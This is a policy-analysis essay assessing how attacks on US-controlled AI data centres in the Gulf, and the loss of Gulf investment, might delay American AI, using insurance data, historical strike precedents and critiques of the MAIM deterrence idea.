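The largest effect of an attack might be to make American laboratories less cautious, which could easily speed up American AI instead of slowing it. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026 over safety concerns. If an attack made such pauses politically impossible, the laboratories could recover most of a three-week delay by never pausing again. Wildeford and Delaney warn that opponents could portray any slowdown negotiated under threat as giving in to blackmail.

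### Insurers, investors and host governments

An attacker may care less about laboratories than about the people who decide whether to build in the region. A drone costs far less than a data centre, and one successful strike can raise costs for every similar project nearby. Investors may react the same way even if no one proves who was responsible.

The effect can spread to the price of insurance. In the Gulf, $100 million of war cover cost $250,000 a year before the war and $5 million by April 2026, according to an executive at the insurance broker Aon quoted in *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* (Hoffman, 2026). Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite this as a nineteen-fold rise, but it is strictly twentyfold.

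The amount of insurance available fell more sharply than its price rose. A developer could previously insure one property for up to $3 billion, but by April the executive thought the maximum was probably $100 million. That is less than 1% of the estimated $13 billion cost of Stargate UAE's first phase.

Owners of large data centres already carry much of the risk themselves. The largest insurance packages for events like storms and fires typically cover up to $8.5 billion on projects worth up to $25 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Data centres are straining the insurance market*. Losing war cover would matter less to Microsoft, which can pay for a new building from its profits, than to a small cloud company whose lenders require insurance.

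Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate how all this affects the UAE's appeal by comparing the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. Non-IT costs in the table, such as construction and cooling, are all costs except those of the computing equipment.

| Scenario for the UAE | Construction delay | Rise in non-IT costs | War premium per year, as a share of capital cost | Value compared with an American site |
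|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | None | None | None | 3.5% higher; UAE ranks first |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% | 1.7% lower |
| Prolonged war | 1 year | 20% | 1% | 7.8% lower; UAE ranks sixth |

The prolonged case may still be too mild. It assumes an annual premium of 1%, while Aon quoted 5% of the insured sum in April. But that quote dates from the fifth week of the war, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues stress that good data on the war's effects are scarce.

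Construction has held up better than the model might suggest. EnterpriseAM reports that work on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf continued without broad stoppages. It also reports that in September Microsoft announced plans to invest over $10 billion in the region by 2030, $2 billion of it new. State-backed Emirati firms kept building the Abu Dhabi campus after adding protection for workers, according to The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*. The Middle East Institute argues that the war has not changed the fundamental reasons for building in the Gulf.

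Projects already under construction are a poor test of whether the attacks have deterred investors, because abandoning them wastes the money already spent. A consultant told EnterpriseAM that several developers' boards had become more cautious about new commitments. If the attacks have had a large effect on investment, it will mostly be through campuses that developers never announce, which are hard to count.

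*What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that officials in Gulf host countries are asking whether closeness to the United States made them safer or made them a target. The UAE had tied itself most closely to the United States and Israel, and CSIS argues that Iran attacked it more fiercely than its more cautious neighbours. Iran is encouraging these doubts. In October the speaker of its parliament announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" to punish countries that help the AI companies Iran objects to.

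If a host country turned away from American companies, China might gain more from that than from the destruction of the chips. The Asia Society notes that the Emirati company G42 had to phase out Huawei equipment under its deal with Microsoft, and that Humain, a Saudi AI company, promised not to buy any. Iran then put G42 on its list of targets, as the only non-American company on it. Yet neither host could easily switch to Huawei, because it makes less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia. CSIS expects the Gulf states to seek more independence from Washington without a dramatic break.

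### Gulf capital

Gulf states also help pay for data centres and laboratories in the United States. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (April 2026) considered this funding more important to AI than the Gulf's own data centres. It described a high risk that a long war would disrupt the funding, but put the amount at tens of billions of dollars a year and called it "significant, but not critical". The world may soon spend more than $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, most of it from the cash flows of large technology companies and from bond markets.

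OpenAI and Anthropic are more exposed than those large companies because they depend on outside investors. Anthropic's chief executive estimated in a leaked memo that at least $100 billion was available in the Middle East, and the company decided to seek some of it despite his moral reservations.

Lost oil exports could indirectly reduce a laboratory's funding. With less oil revenue, governments run deficits and draw on their sovereign wealth funds, which then have less to invest. A laboratory would have to find other investors, perhaps on worse terms, and might sign smaller contracts for compute. The effect on its models would appear months or years later. Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure in late 2026, so a $5 billion shortfall in fundraising would equal six or seven weeks of that spending.

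By October the first steps had begun, but state funds were still investing heavily. Kuwait and Qatar had budget deficits of $23.1 billion and $5.8 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE’s Mubadala leads as Mena SWFs spend Dh374 billion despite US-Iran war* (2026). State funds in the Middle East and North Africa invested $102 billion in the first nine months of the year, 45% of it in the United States. At that pace, their total for 2026 would be well below 2025's but still the second highest on record. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, joined financing rounds for both OpenAI and Anthropic. Martin (2026), in *Gulf SWFs on track for major investments despite war*, likewise describes one of the funds' most active years ever.

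A rough upper limit for the damage is possible. Technology made up almost 30% of what the funds invested, or about $40 billion a year. That is 4% of $1 trillion. If all of it went into US-controlled compute, then disappeared without anyone replacing it, American deliveries might be 4% lower:

| Cause of the lag | After one year (months) | After two years (months) |
|---|---|---|
| All foreign sites destroyed, deliveries unchanged | 0.6 | 0.2 |
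| No chips destroyed, deliveries 4% lower | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Lost investment would do less harm at first than lost chips, but the loss would continue each year, while the effect of losing the chips would fade. Within two years, the lost investment could delay American AI more than destroying every foreign site would. The true effect would be smaller than this estimate, because much of the $40 billion goes to other kinds of technology and other investors would replace some of the money.

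An attack on data centres would not by itself cut off Gulf capital. Gulf funds came under pressure because Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about 20 million barrels of oil a day. Pipelines that avoid the strait let Saudi Arabia and the UAE export little more than a quarter of that amount. To cut off Gulf capital, an attacker would need to fight a regional war rather than carry out a limited or deniable strike.

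### Three earlier attacks

States have attacked each other's industries and nuclear programmes before, and estimates of the resulting delay have often conflicted.

In August and October 1943, American bombers attacked the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt, which made about half of Germany's supply. Planners hoped that a shortage of bearings would cripple aircraft and tank production. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, the official post-war study, found that the August raid cut Schweinfurt's output to about a third. But the Americans lost about 60 bombers in the October raid and did not return for four months. Germany dispersed the industry, redesigned equipment to use other bearings and drew on its stocks. The survey found no evidence of a measurable effect on essential war production.

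Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, thought the raids came closer to success. He wrote in his memoirs that repeated attacks on all the bearing factories would have stopped arms production within about four months. His claim is compatible with the survey, which assessed only the raids that took place.

Compute cannot be stockpiled as bearings can, so users would lose a data centre's output at once. Many machine tools in Schweinfurt's bearing factories survived when the buildings collapsed, whereas a data centre's computing equipment, which makes up about 70% to 80% of its capital cost, may be lost with the building. However, Schweinfurt had half of Germany's bearing production, while all the foreign sites together have about 11% of US-controlled compute, and destroying them would leave the chip factories untouched.

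Israel's air strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 is closer to an attack under MAIM, because Israel wanted to stop a project before it became dangerous. The strike destroyed the French-built reactor before it started operating. The United Nations Security Council condemned the strike, and the United States delayed deliveries of fighter aircraft to Israel. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor and had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait nine years later, which defenders of the strike count as a success.

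In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq had no organised weapons programme before Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, and began a secret one in response. The new programme had to use a slower technical route, but by 1991 it had brought Iraq close to a weapon. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist whose claims others have disputed, said the programme grew from 400 people and $400 million to 7,000 people and $10 billion.

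The United States could not respond on that scale. Iraq could multiply its spending 25 times because it started with a small programme, but 25 times this year's American spending on compute clusters would be about half of the country's GDP. An attack would be more likely to change who gets the chips, and how cautiously they use them, than to multiply the American effort.

Estimates of delay conflict most openly for the June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear program. Israel attacked nuclear sites and killed scientists, and the United States then struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. President Trump said the attack had "obliterated" the sites. A leaked preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency,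 said Iran might resume some enrichment within months.

Iran responded to the first strikes by firing missiles at an American air base in Qatar and suspending cooperation with International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors, who could no longer verify the location of its most highly enriched uranium. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again eight months later, so they evidently did not think the first strikes had been enough. Qatar was attacked because it hosted American forces, as were the Gulf states that now host American data centres.

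Since governments disagree so widely about bombed nuclear plants, an attacker could hardly be confident of how long a laboratory would take to recover. A finished model, like the uranium that Iran may have saved, could also survive the destruction of the facility that made it. The model is far easier to save because its owner can keep copies in several countries. American companies can also recover in more ways than Iran could, because they can buy or rent new equipment openly.

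### Can a threat of a few weeks' delay deter?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction works only if the threat of attack persuades a government to hold back its most dangerous AI projects, so a successful attack alone is not enough.

Wildeford and Delaney argue that the threat of such an attack lacks most of what makes nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so a rival can always take one more small step without giving clear grounds for war. Outsiders may not know how capable a system is or who sabotaged it. The victim can also rebuild its data centres or move the work. Governments regard training a model as legitimate and a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage, so the attacker would begin with little sympathy.

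*Refining MAIM*, an essay by one author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reaches a similar conclusion from deterrence theory. It distinguishes *deterrence by denial*, which convinces an opponent that its project will fail, from *deterrence by punishment*, which convinces an opponent that retaliation would outweigh the benefits of success. MAIM relies mainly on denial, but sabotage usually only slows a project down. Even the Stuxnet computer worm probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. The essay's author has also watched players in war games sabotage each other's AI projects, and has never seen this stop AI development.

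Defenders of MAIM have answered some of these points. A comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, apparently by one of the MAIM paper's authors, proposes a clear limit under which no state may run thousands of AI systems that do AI research without people. The commenter expects this process to take months, which would give rivals time to notice and disrupt it. Governments could negotiate further limits. MIRI replies that the process might be too fast for anyone to stop, and that waiting until it begins leaves almost no margin for error.

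The commenter also argues that a lead of a few months may become decisive once AI accelerates its own development, so rivals would then have more reason to act. The commenter adds that states can cripple such projects because they need huge concentrations of compute. This reasoning supports threatening the main American campuses much more than threatening foreign sites, where no laboratory is known to have trained a frontier model.

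The threat against foreign sites is weak because destroying all of them, even without American retaliation, would take only about ten days off a lead of six to nine months. A government that expected to stay ahead even after the worst such attack would have no reason to give up the race.

The threat is somewhat stronger as punishment. Replacing all the foreign-hosted compute would cost nearly $150 billion, which might well deter companies from building in exposed countries. But even if they gave up every foreign site and never replaced the capacity, American compute would stay only about a month and a half behind where it would otherwise have been, and less if they installed the chips at home. So the threat could change where American companies build without making them build much less.

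A limited strike could still work as a warning. MIRI's essay accepts that an attacker who escalates gradually from small attacks may convince its opponent that it is serious. But the next step after the foreign sites would be an attack on the United States itself, and the attacker would have to be willing to carry it out. Wildeford and Delaney think Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

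A MIRI proposal would move the limits to a much earlier stage, such as making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres, where violations are easier to see and prevent. Both governments would then have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI years before either could be sure the danger was real.
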